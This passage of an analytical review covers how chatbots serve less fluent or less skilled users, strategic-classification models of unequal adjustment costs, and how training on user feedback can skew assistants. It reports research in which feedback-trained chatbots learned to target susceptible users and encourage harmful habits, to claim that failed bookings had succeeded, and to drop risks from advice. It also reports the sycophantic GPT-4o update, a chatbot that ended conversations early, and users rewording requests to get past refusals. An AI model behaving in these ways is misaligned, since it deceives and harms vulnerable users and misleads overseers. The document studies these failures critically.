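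### Answers that vary with the person asking

The calculation assumes that the novice and the expert receive equally good answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) tests that assumption. The researchers put a short user biography before multiple-choice questions and varied the person's education, level of English and country of origin. They gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B 817 questions from a test of truthfulness and 1,000 about science. Each question has the same right answer for everyone, so explaining things more simply to a beginner would not in itself lower a model's score. The researchers also counted refusals and looked for condescending language. They concluded that the models' poor performance disproportionately affects vulnerable users, though all three models are now old.

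A more recent experiment varied how the request was written and left out the biography. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) made 190,911 variants of real requests for writing help, in English that ranged from less to more fluent. They then evaluated the answers of 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but they mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the request. Answers to the least fluent requests were substantially worse overall than answers to the most fluent.

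Here the system harms its partner by adapting, much as the stronger model did in the maze when it copied a weaker model's vague opening. Someone who uses simple English to ask for a job application still needs a good application. An assistant could match the user's English when explaining something to them, but not when writing something for other people to read.

Answers can also be harder to read than the questions. Anthropic (2026) estimated in its June Economic Index report that Claude's answers require, on average, about one more year of education to understand than users' requests. The gap was close to zero for emails and blog posts. Part of the gap may exist only because people type short, informal requests, but users who struggle to read an answer will also struggle to check it.

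### Helping someone who will not ask again

Potts and Sudhof advise people to question answers and refine their goals, and they want designers to encourage this even if it makes users less satisfied in the moment. This leaves users to do the adapting. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, apply a different principle to language models, Tesler's law from software design. Under this law, a system's complexity can move between users and designers but can't disappear, and designers of mass-market software should take it on if that saves each of millions of users a minute.

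An assistant can take on some of the work by asking one question before it starts. As with the photo of the medicine label, asking is worthwhile mainly for users who wouldn't correct a wrong guess. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure which of two letters someone wants. Answering a question takes the user 1 minute, correcting a wrong letter takes 2, and leaving it uncorrected wastes the equivalent of 20.

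| | Expected cost of guessing | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| **User who corrects mistakes** | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 minutes | 1 minute |
| **User who accepts the first answer** | 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes | 1 minute |

Asking the question loses the first user 0.6 minutes and saves the second 3 minutes. If the assistant can't tell the two kinds of user apart, asking everyone saves time on average unless more than five in six users correct mistakes. Once the assistant is more than 95% sure, it should stop asking either kind. It could also stop asking people who have already corrected it, so that experts lose time only at the start.

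These calculations hold only if the user can answer the question. Almost anyone can say who will read a letter, but the person who most needs help may not be able to answer a question about tone or format. A good question is also one whose answer would change the letter.

Stating an assumption avoids the delay of asking the user a question. If an assistant writes "this assumes you rent from a private landlord", a tenant in public housing who reads that line can see that the answer may not apply and object. Stating assumptions doesn't help users catch false statements of fact, because they would need to know the facts already.

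For errors of that kind, the assistant has to check its own work. With the missing columns, Gemini would have needed to look up the real names before writing any code. Ma and colleagues suggest a smaller step for tools that can't do this. When a student repeats "fix it" after the same error, the tool would tell the student to run one line of code that lists the columns and copy the exact name. Ma and colleagues haven't tested whether this helps.

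Coding agents already run and test much of their own work. In its June report, Anthropic found that a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while a typical session in its coding agent, Claude Code, took one request. People iterate much less with the agent, but these counts don't measure whether the posts are as good. The novices who reached verified success only half as often as other users were also using Claude Code, so by April 2026 an agent that did more by itself had not removed the gap.

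Doing everything for a novice may also keep them from learning. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people solve puzzles from the board games Connect Four and Othello with an assistant, then solve similar ones alone. People tended to do better alone if the assistant had explained the position (a correlation of 0.23) and worse if it had given them the next move (−0.24). These are only correlations, and the study included only people who had passed a test of writing requests for an AI, so the least skilled users were missing.

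Explanations are worth the extra reading for a student who will sit an exam without the assistant. Someone who needs one letter to a landlord may not want to learn how to write the next one. The assistant can find out which kind of help to give by asking one question about what the user wants the letter for.

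## When people pay different prices for adjusting to a system

Rewording a request takes a fluent writer a few seconds, while someone writing in a third language may need ten minutes and a dictionary. A system that tracks only whether people adapt will class the second person as rigid, when adapting is actually harder for them. Researchers have studied such differences most closely in *strategic classification*, which models how institutions such as banks and universities score people. The institution chooses and publishes a scoring rule, knowing that people will change whatever the rule measures.

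### One cut-off for two groups

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, give the example of the SAT, an American university entrance test. A preparation course can raise a student's score without making the student any readier for university. If x is the original score and y the score after preparation, a student in group g gets

$$f(y) - \big(c_g(y) - c_g(x)\big)$$

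Here f(y) is 1 if the university accepts the student and 0 if it doesn't, and the rest is the cost of moving from x to y. The student's best response is to raise their score exactly to the cut-off if that costs no more than 1, and otherwise to do nothing. The university wants to accept students whose *original* score was high enough, so it picks the cut-off that produces the fewest mistakes after students have responded.

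Suppose that people with an original score of 5 or more are qualified. Group A pays 1 per point of change and group B pays 2, so members of A can rise by 1 point and members of B by half a point. If all the applicants came from A, a cut-off of 6 would let in exactly the qualified ones. For B alone, the right cut-off would be 5.5. Institutions can seldom use a different cut-off for each group, especially if the law protects the groups from unequal treatment, so they have to compromise:

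| Cut-off | Unqualified people who get in | Qualified people who don't |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Members of A from 4.5 to 5 | None |
| 5.75 | Members of A from 4.75 to 5 | Members of B from 5 to 5.25 |
| 6 | None | Members of B from 5 to 5.5 |

Hu and colleagues prove that any cut-off worth considering wrongly accepts people only from the group that can adjust more easily, and wrongly rejects people only from the group that finds adjusting harder. In the example, cut-offs below 5.5 or above 6 aren't worth considering because they would add mistakes without preventing any.

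If the two groups are the same size and scores are evenly spread, all three cut-offs in the table are equally accurate. Their accuracy differs if each extra point costs more than the last, as seems likely with exam preparation. If B's costs are also a fixed multiple of A's and both kinds of mistake count equally, the highest cut-off in the range is the most accurate, and the only mistakes are rejections of qualified members of B.

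According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), most work in this field assumes that people change only what the rule measures, not their real qualifications. If the course taught something useful, accepting the people who took it would be correct, but members of A would still find it easier to become qualified.

### When a subsidy backfires

An obvious remedy is to pay part of group B's costs. Say the cut-off is 5.5 and the institution starts paying half. Members of B now pay 1 per point, the same as members of A, so a cut-off of 6 would sort both groups perfectly. An institution that cares about accuracy will therefore raise the cut-off to 6.

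| Applicant | Cut-off 5.5, no subsidy | Cut-off 6, half of B's costs paid |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, score 4.75 | Gets in, pays 0.75 | Doesn't get in |
| Group A, score 5.25 | Gets in, pays 0.25 | Gets in, pays 0.75 |
| Group B, score 5.25 | Gets in, pays 0.50 | Gets in, pays 0.75 |
| Group B, score 5.75 | Gets in, pays nothing | Gets in, pays 0.25 |

Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy can leave no applicant better off, even when the institution chooses the subsidy and cut-off that suit it best. Applicants who receive the subsidy don't gain either, because the institution also raises the cut-off, which harms them more than the subsidy helps. In one example, with scores from 0 to 1, the institution pays 44% of group B's costs and raises the cut-off from 0.40 to 0.55. Some qualified members of B who used to get in no longer do. Hu and colleagues also construct cases in which the institution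 and both groups would, on average, be better off if nobody could change their score.

Subsidies don't always fail. If the cut-off had started at 5.75, the same change would have let in the qualified members of B whom that cut-off excluded. Hu and colleagues suggest that an institution offering a subsidy should keep classifying people as it did before. Leaving the cut-off at 5.5 would make the subsidy benefit group B, but unqualified members of B with scores from 4.5 to 5 would also get in, as their counterparts in A already do.

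### Why a higher bar widens the gap

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure what the rule costs the people it ought to accept. Their *social burden* is the average amount that a qualified person would have to pay to get in, whether or not they decide it is worth paying. Suppose the qualified people in both groups have the same spread of original scores, and B's costs are κ times A's. B's burden is then κ times A's, and the gap between them is

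$$\text{gap} = (\kappa - 1) \times \text{burden on A}$$

Raising the cut-off never lowers A's burden, so it never narrows the gap and usually widens it. In the example, κ is 2. With a cut-off of 5.5, a person who scores 5 needs 0.5 units of effort to reach it if they are in group A and 1 if they are in group B. With a cut-off of 6, the member of A needs 1 and the member of B needs 2, so the member of B gives up, because acceptance is worth only 1.

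Institutions still have a reason to raise the cut-off, because doing so can make their decisions more accurate. Milli and colleagues prove that, under fairly general assumptions about the effort or money it takes to adapt, any rule that is more accurate than one that ignores gaming also puts a greater burden on qualified people. They argue that institutions should weigh accuracy against this burden and often accept less accuracy. For instance, a university might drop a test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if the test barely improves its decisions.

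Adjusting to a system can be harder for some people than for others for reasons that have little to do with money. Many American universities let academics of either sex delay their tenure decision by a year after having a child. Milli and colleagues cite evidence that this policy widened the gap between the shares of men and women who got tenure, probably because the men had more time for research during that year.

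They also looked at 301,536 American credit scores. Among people who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so a higher cut-off widened the gap in burden even when the researchers assumed that raising a score by a point was equally hard for everyone. They had no data on what people actually spend to raise their scores.

A cut-off can also be unfair to individuals. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) describes people with nearly equal qualifications who pay different amounts for the same decision because one is just below the cut-off. If the only way to raise a score is a course that costs 0.5, someone at 5.74 has to buy it and someone at 5.75 doesn't.

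### When people know only part of the rule

Banks don't reveal exactly how they score applicants, so people have to guess what will raise their scores. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, model this by showing each person the scoring rule with random noise added. They distinguish three regimes by comparing two groups' net gains from adjusting. The group that can adjust more easily gains more than the other in *exploitation*, the same in *neutrality*, and less in *burden*.

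For a simple case, let each unit of change be worth 1, and let a change of size d cost d²/2 in group A and d² in group B. With full information, a member of A changes by 1 and gains 0.5, while a member of B changes by half as much and gains 0.25. Now suppose that people see a noisy version of the rule, with noise of variance σ², and take it at face value. The average gains are (1 − σ²)/2 in A and (1 − σ²)/4 in B:

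| Noise σ² | Average gain in A | Average gain in B | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Exploitation |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Neutrality |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.25 | Burden |

When there is a lot of noise, members of A lose more because they can change more easily and so make bigger changes in the wrong direction. In this case the groups become equal only when neither gains anything. In the example Avasarala and colleagues use, the gains meet at about 0.03, down from 0.38 and 0.17 under full information. They acknowledge that both groups do best when they know the whole rule, so an institution that kept its rule vague for fairness would make everyone worse off.

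People who weigh noisy information against what they already believed waste less effort, and the gap between groups stays bounded. The gap is often smallest when the institution reveals part of the rule. But groups may also start with different knowledge. For example, someone with a steady job may know how a bank treats payslips, while a gig worker knows more about how it treats irregular income.

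### How speed decides who leads

In the model so far, the institution moves first and the public responds. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the order depends on how often each side updates. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can tailor their emails to it, so the filter's designers lead. If the designers retrain it every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to think about how the filter will react, and they lead. The slower side leads because the faster side has time to find its best response before the slower side moves again.

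Ride-hailing companies' pricing software reacts almost at once to a shortage of drivers, so groups of drivers have switched off the app together, waited for fares to rise and then switched it back on.

Both sides can be better off when the public leads. Suppose a bank uses a single measure, with a standard deviation of 1, to predict how well people will repay, and everyone can inflate that measure by up to 2 points at no cost. If no one inflates it, the bank gives it a weight of 1. If everyone inflates it by m, the most accurate weight falls to 1/(1 + m²), and people's predicted repayment rises by m/(1 + m²).

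| | Bank leads | Public leads |
|---|---|---|
| **Inflation, m** | 2 | 1 |
| **Weight on the measure** | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Rise in people's predictions** | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Bank's extra prediction error** | 0.4 | 0.25 |

When the bank leads, it fixes the weight for a long time, so everyone inflates the measure as much as possible. When the public leads, people know that inflating it by more than 1 point would lower their predictions, because the bank would trust the measure much less.

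This calculation treats the public as one player. A single applicant has almost no effect on the weight, so each would still be tempted to go to 2 points. The drivers got their result by acting together. The institution usually has more control over who leads, because large platforms can monitor how fast the public changes and set their own pace accordingly, as Zrnic and colleagues point out. The follower doesn't necessarily lose, though in the bargaining models the faster learners often accepted less.

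### How far the model applies to assistants

*Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) distinguishes predictions *about* people, as in lending, from predictions made *for* them, as in search engines. In the second case, both the users and the designers want the system to be right. The same is true when someone asks a chatbot for a letter, since they aren't trying to get one they don't deserve. The designers then have no reason to guard against users who adjust, and good reason to explain how the system works so that users can adjust well.

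The unequal prices remain, however. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, model a user who keeps improving a request until further effort isn't worth it. The quality of the result is then

$$Q^* = 1 - \frac{k}{\theta s}$$

where k is the price of a unit of effort, θ is the capability of the AI and s is the user's skill at writing requests. Doubling the price of effort lowers quality exactly as much as halving skill does. With k = 0.1 and θ = 0.5, a user with a skill of 0.8 gets a quality of 0.75 and a user with a skill of 0.4 gets 0.5. If θ doubles, they get 0.875 and 0.75. A better AI therefore halves the gap in quality, whereas a higher cut-off widens the gap in burden. The less skilled user still puts in more effort, though, and once that is subtracted the gap shrinks only from 0.25 to 0.21.

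Jahani and colleagues also tested how much users' adjustments matter. In December 2023, 1,893 people tried to recreate a picture with either the image generator DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. The results with DALL-E 3 were better, but giving it the requests people had written for DALL-E 2 produced only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people at all skill levels changing how they wrote their requests. For a third group, GPT-4 rewrote the requests without telling them, which eliminated 58% of the improvement. A system that adapts on users' behalf can therefore make results worse if it misjudges what they want, although a current model would probably rewrite requests better.

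These participants had to make at least ten attempts and could win a bonus that tripled their pay. Ordinary users seem to adjust much less. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Copilot in 2024. The complexity of their messages rose by only 6% to 10% as they used it. Differences between light and heavy users were present from the start and were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. Strategic classification assumes that everyone finds their best response, but most of these people apparently didn't look for one. With habits this stable, users may well adapt more slowly than developers, even when developers update a chatbot only every few months. That wouldn't make users leaders in any useful sense, because they don't choose their habits with the developers' response in mind.

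Some users can't adapt to a system. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than answers in English, Chinese or Brazilian Portuguese. A bilingual user can switch to English, but someone who speaks only Swahili can't. People who write in imperfect English could revise their requests, but the improvement in each answer may be too small to justify the work. Zhou and colleagues estimate that one more point on a four-point scale for one aspect of fluency raises the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. It may be sensible to leave each request as it is, but the person still gets slightly worse answers for years.

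Honest adjustments can also mislead developers. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, points out that people who have learned that an assistant can't do something may not ask its successor, so developers testing the new version can miss the improvement. In another of Li's examples, two assistants each write a usable routine email 90% of the time, but one writes so well that most users go on to ask it for something harder. The better writer's overall success rate is 81%, compared with 87% for the other, even though it is at least as good at both kinds of email.

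The original model fits assistants best when they screen requests. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests that look dangerous, but someone with a harmful aim can keep rewording a request until it gets through. If the developers respond by making the chatbot stricter, it will also refuse more honest people, such as a nurse who asks bluntly, in a second language, how much of a drug would kill a patient. As with the cut-off of 5.75, the chatbot wrongly helps harmful users who find rewording easy and wrongly refuses honest users who find it hard.

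## How training on user feedback can favour some users over others

A nurse who gets an unhelpful refusal and closes the window leaves no rating. If developers train the next version of the chatbot on ratings, it will learn from the people who stayed and rated it. That could favour users who adapt, because they may send more of the feedback. Each version would then suit them better, the people it doesn't suit would leave, and the next version would learn from an even narrower group. Data from real users support some of these steps, mathematical models support others, and the rest are only inferences.

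### Who sends feedback

Most messages contain no feedback. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages from the free ChatGPT service that Potts and Sudhof studied. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Deliberate ratings are even rarer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages.

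Feedback also comes from an unusual set of conversations. Hearts are concentrated in conversations involving emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to say goodbye. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the messages that users sent later in long conversations. They counted rewording a request as feedback, which may partly explain why their figure is so much higher than Peng and colleagues'. Users who keep correcting the chatbot send many of these signals, but those who leave after one answer send none. Potts and Sudhof found that skilled users push back, while novices mostly accept the answers they get.

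Developers also have to decide whether a user's follow-up message shows satisfaction with the answer. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as mild approval because it suggests that the user is engaged, while Liu and colleagues treat a request for missing information as a complaint. A tenant who asks what "arrears" means could therefore count as satisfied in one dataset and dissatisfied in the other. People who struggle to understand answers probably ask more of these questions, so this decision affects them most.

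A small amount of feedback can shift the balance between refusing too much and refusing too little. Peng and colleagues used user feedback to train a *reward model*, the second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. Of their 186,000 examples, 572 (about three in a thousand) were complaints about refusals that had been correct. After they fixed the labels on those, the smaller of their two reward models preferred a proper refusal to an unsafe answer in 90% of test cases, compared with 29% without the fix. But the version without the fix did better on harmless requests like the nurse's, preferring the helpful answer in 97% of cases, compared with 72%.

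Praise can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues also studied Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Requests that led to praise there were more poorly written and slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the model for going along with attempts to get round its safety training. But on the free ChatGPT service, the requests that led to praise were the best written.

Han and colleagues show what happens when a company trains on such signals. They trained a model to predict which answers would get a heart, then used its predictions as an extra reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million requests each:

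| | No reward for hearts | Small reward | Larger reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change in the rate of hearts** | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| **Change in helpfulness score** | – | −4% | −16% |
| **Answers containing "bye"** | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Because hearts often come at the end of a conversation, the chatbot started ending conversations, sometimes when the user had barely begun. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with a question about half as often. Many of the lost questions were probably just "How can I help you further?", but assistants also use questions to find out what inexperienced users need.

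The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, at 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The fall in helpfulness is in scores from another reward model, trained on paid raters' judgements, so it doesn't prove that users got worse help. Still, someone who uses the chatbot to write letters and never sends hearts had little to gain from the change and risked getting less helpful answers.

These experiments show that feedback over-represents some kinds of conversation and that training on it moves a chatbot towards them. But because they count messages rather than people, they can't show whether disabled people or those writing in a second language send less feedback than others, though that seems likely.

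### What averaging does to a minority

Developers usually fit one reward model to everybody's preferences. Suppose that 70% of the comparisons they collect favour a short answer and 30% a long one. The standard method gives each answer a score r and assumes that

$$P(\text{short preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{short}} - r_{\text{long}})}}$$

This equals 0.7 when the short answer scores 0.85 more than the long one. So far, the reward model reflects the split correctly. The developers then adjust the chatbot to earn the highest score. Because the short answer always scores higher, the highest-scoring chatbot gives everyone a short answer, including the minority who prefer the long one.

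In practice, developers limit how far the chatbot can move from its starting version. With the usual form of limit, the chance of each answer after training is proportional to

$$(\text{its chance before training}) \times e^{\,r/\beta}$$

where a larger β keeps the chatbot closer to where it started. The share of short answers after training is then:

| Short answers before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
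|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | 84% | Over 99.9% |

With a loose limit, the preferences of the 30% have almost no influence. A tight limit protects them only if the starting version was balanced. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the starting version tends to fit the majority already, and proposes separate starting versions for the majority and the minority.

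A group's influence depends on its share of the feedback, so even a majority of users can be outweighed. If 60% of users want long answers but send feedback a third as often as the rest, two-thirds of the feedback will favour short ones. Averaging preferences can also cause problems when groups are the same size. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) sets up three equal groups of simulated raters, who want concise answers of 20 to 35 words, technical ones of 40 to 60 or detailed ones of 60 to 90, so no single length suits all three.

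*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that averaging users' preferences treats disagreement as noise, and that some users are in the minority on formality, detail and style together. If users split 70 to 30 on each of the three and the splits are unrelated, only 2.7% are in the minority on all three, but about two-thirds are in the minority on at least one and so have something to lose from averaging.

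Averaging feedback mathematically produces this neglect, but how much occurs in real products is much less certain because a chatbot also responds to the request itself. Someone who writes "explain this in detail" will probably get a long answer whatever the average rater prefers. Averaging therefore does most harm to people who don't state their preference, perhaps because they don't know that they can. That would favour flexible users, who can ask again, but none of these papers tests this inference.

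### When badly served users leave

People can also stop using a system that serves them badly. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled what happens when developers keep retraining on whoever remains. In each period, some of a group's users stay and some new ones arrive:

$$\text{users next period} = \text{retention} \times \text{users now} + \text{arrivals}$$

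If retention stays the same, the group settles at arrivals / (1 − retention). Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups arrive every period, and that the system serves the first group somewhat better. The developers then retrain on a pool of data that comes mostly from the first group:

| | First group | Second group | Second group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retention 0.9 and 0.8** | 1,000 users | 500 users | 33% |
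| **After retraining: 0.92 and 0.7** | 1,250 users | 333 users | 21% |

The next round of retraining would start from the 21%. The total number of users has risen from 1,500 to 1,583, so a company that monitors only that number would count the change as a success.

Training on feedback can favour one group even when the groups start out equal. In a simple example, a system has one setting, which half the users want at −1 and half at +1, and developers choose the value with the smallest average distance from what users want. With 500 users on each side, every value from −1 to +1 is equally good. If 501 users want −1 and 499 want +1, developers choose −1, which gives the smaller group the worst service in the range, and more of its members leave. Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that began equally accurate for two groups of equal size. Chance fluctuations gave one group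 an advantage, and after 500 rounds the other had almost vanished from the data.

The researchers tested part of this with 1,000 people, who retyped tweets using an autocomplete system and then said whether they would keep using it. Half got tweets in African-American English and half in standard American English. The researchers estimated long-run retention for the African-American English group at about 0.7 with ordinary training. The answers came from real people, but the researchers simulated the change over time. Participants also typed the tweets they were assigned, whatever their own dialect, and people who say they would stop using a system may not actually stop.

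Data from Meta's chatbot give some support to the assumption that dissatisfied people leave. Han and colleagues found that when the share of thumbs-down in a user's first-day ratings was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of that person still being active in the second week were 7% lower. This is a correlation, and it covers only one step of the loop in which departures change the data and the new model drives more people away. The full loop has been modelled but not demonstrated for chatbots.

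Some users cannot leave, such as employees who have to use the assistant their company bought. They stay in the user count, but if they never complain, developers learn as little from them as if they had left.

### Harm aimed at easily influenced users

Adapting seems to help in the cases so far, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found one in which it does harm, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with ordinary safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its answers. After each batch of conversations, they trained the chatbot to give more answers like those in the best-rated sixteenth and fewer like those in the worst-rated sixteenth. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

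They did this in four settings:

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot did after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Therapy talk** | Wants to continue a harmful habit, such as drinking or gambling | Encouraged it |
| **Booking** | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool has failed out of sight | Said that the booking had gone through, or talked the user out of the trip |
| **Advice** | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Left out the risks, so that more users tried it |
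| **Politics** | Asks about a divisive topic | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, developed them too.

In those tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy setting with two groups of users. Users in the first group were described in their profiles as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they rated encouragement highly. The others were independent and rated sound advice highly. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their profiles and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the profiles didn't call anyone gullible.

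A made-up example shows why such a small group is enough. In it, the 2% approve of encouragement 90% of the time and sound advice 50% of the time, while everyone else approves of encouragement 10% of the time and sound advice 80% of the time.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 79.4% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement for the 2%, sound advice for the rest | 80.2% |

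The other 98% of users protect the 2% only as long as the chatbot can't tell the two groups apart. Once it can, harming the 2% raises average approval, so a company that compared versions by approval would choose the harmful version.

Flexible users, who readily took up the chatbot's suggestions, got worse service than independent users, who were harder to sway. One profile of a flexible user described a man who had smoked for 25 years, had just learned that he had high blood pressure, and tended to follow suggestions without questioning them. Someone like that might well have followed good advice. Flexibility can therefore hurt people who go along with whatever answer they get, even though it helps those who reword a request until the answer is right.

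A person's susceptibility to manipulation may vary with the situation. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that how much people complied with manipulative messages depended on the wording and context, and that appeals to authority and emotion worked best. Some of the effects remained a week later. Someone who resists persuasion about politics may still be easy to sway after a bad day, so far more people could be vulnerable at some point than the 2% who are vulnerable at any given moment.

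### Safeguards that partly failed

One way Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm was to mix standard safety examples into the training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they had little effect on the chatbot's behaviour in the therapy setting. The examples did improve its scores on public tests, which made it look safer than it was. Those tests were also poor at detecting the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original on tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (flattering people or agreeing with them to please them).

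The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel, which was harder for the filter to recognise as harmful.

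The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic, because the users who tried something harmful always had a good experience and rated the chatbot higher for it. The chatbots are also small and old. The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted harm when feedback can be gamed, but not that any company's training has done so.

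### Evidence from real chatbots

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related patterns in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They searched for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. The most common kind of severe case, which risked distorting someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

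They then analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate. Moderate and severe cases got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Ratings were low when people showed signs of regret after acting on the chatbot's words, for instance by sending a message it wrote for them. But when people appeared to have adopted a false belief, ratings were still above average, presumably because those people didn't know it was false.

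This makes one of the simulations' assumptions more believable, since some real people do reward answers that may harm them. But Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They had it pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 requests written to invite the problem. Its choices were about as likely to be harmful in this way as answers picked at random, so it offered little protection but didn't push the chatbot towards the problem as raw thumbs-up data might.

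In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

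The update did well in most of OpenAI's own tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead, completing the release on 25 April. It began withdrawing the update three days later. It then promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user data look good.

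This is the clearest real case of user feedback helping to make a product worse, though OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The update went to everyone, so it isn't evidence of targeting. OpenAI doesn't say which users were most affected, but it noticed that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse. A chatbot would also need such a memory to treat susceptible people differently.

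### Training for the worst-off group

One remedy is to stop training for the average. Hashimoto and colleagues tried *distributionally robust optimisation*, which gives extra weight to the examples that the system handles worst. Developers choose a threshold η, ignore every example whose error is below it, and minimise the average of

$$(\text{error} - \eta)^2$$

counting the ignored examples as zero. Suppose that 90% of users have an error of 0.2 and 10% have an error of 0.6. In an ordinary average, the smaller group accounts for a quarter of the total error. With η at 0.1, it accounts for 74% of what the developers are trying to reduce. They don't need to know who belongs to the group, or even that it exists.

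In the autocomplete test, this raised the African-American English group's retention from 0.7 to 0.85 and its satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, with a slight loss for the other group. If 100 users arrived each period, the higher retention would double the first group's eventual size, from 333 to 667.

The method works for autocomplete because the system can check its guess against the next word the person types, but a chatbot trained on ratings has no such check. If a novice accepts a bad letter without complaint, the recorded error is zero, and the method will ignore the person it should help. It would also give extra weight to people who complain about correct refusals because, as Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge, a group created by an adversary can look just like a badly served minority.

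For language models, minority users' gains from newer training methods look small so far. The earlier MaxMin-RLHF trains a reward model for each group and optimises for the worst-off group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) lets the groups' reward models share a layer, so that a small group can benefit from what the model learns from a large one. In a dialogue test where the minority was 1% of the data, the minority's win rate was 34% with SharedRep-RLHF and 33% with MaxMin-RLHF.

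In that test, the majority had the lower scores. Training for the worst-off group would then help the majority, so designers who want to protect a minority can't assume that such training will do so.

### Separate models and personalisation

Developers can also keep different preferences separate, as *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* proposes for its three groups of raters. They can go further and personalise the system, so that it learns what each user wants. In principle this removes the averaging problem completely, because users who like long answers can get them without everyone else getting them too.

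But personalisation needs information about each person, and users who send no feedback supply very little. Personalisation also gives the chatbot the kind of information it used to find the 2% in Williams and colleagues' experiment. They warn that personalisation gone wrong can be indistinguishable from a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to certain cues. Sharma and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that remembering a person's values might make a chatbot less likely to lead them away from those values.

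Personalisation is far safer when the system remembers that someone uses a screen reader or likes short sentences than when it learns which answers they give a thumbs-up.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI promised more personalisation and more weight on long-term satisfaction. Judging responses by users' later satisfaction would help people who came to regret a message they had sent, but it would do less for those who never find out that a belief is false. Long-term signals are also harder to train on. Han and colleagues could predict heart reactions well, but they caution that continued use of the chatbot is much harder to model.

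### Finding out what silent users needed

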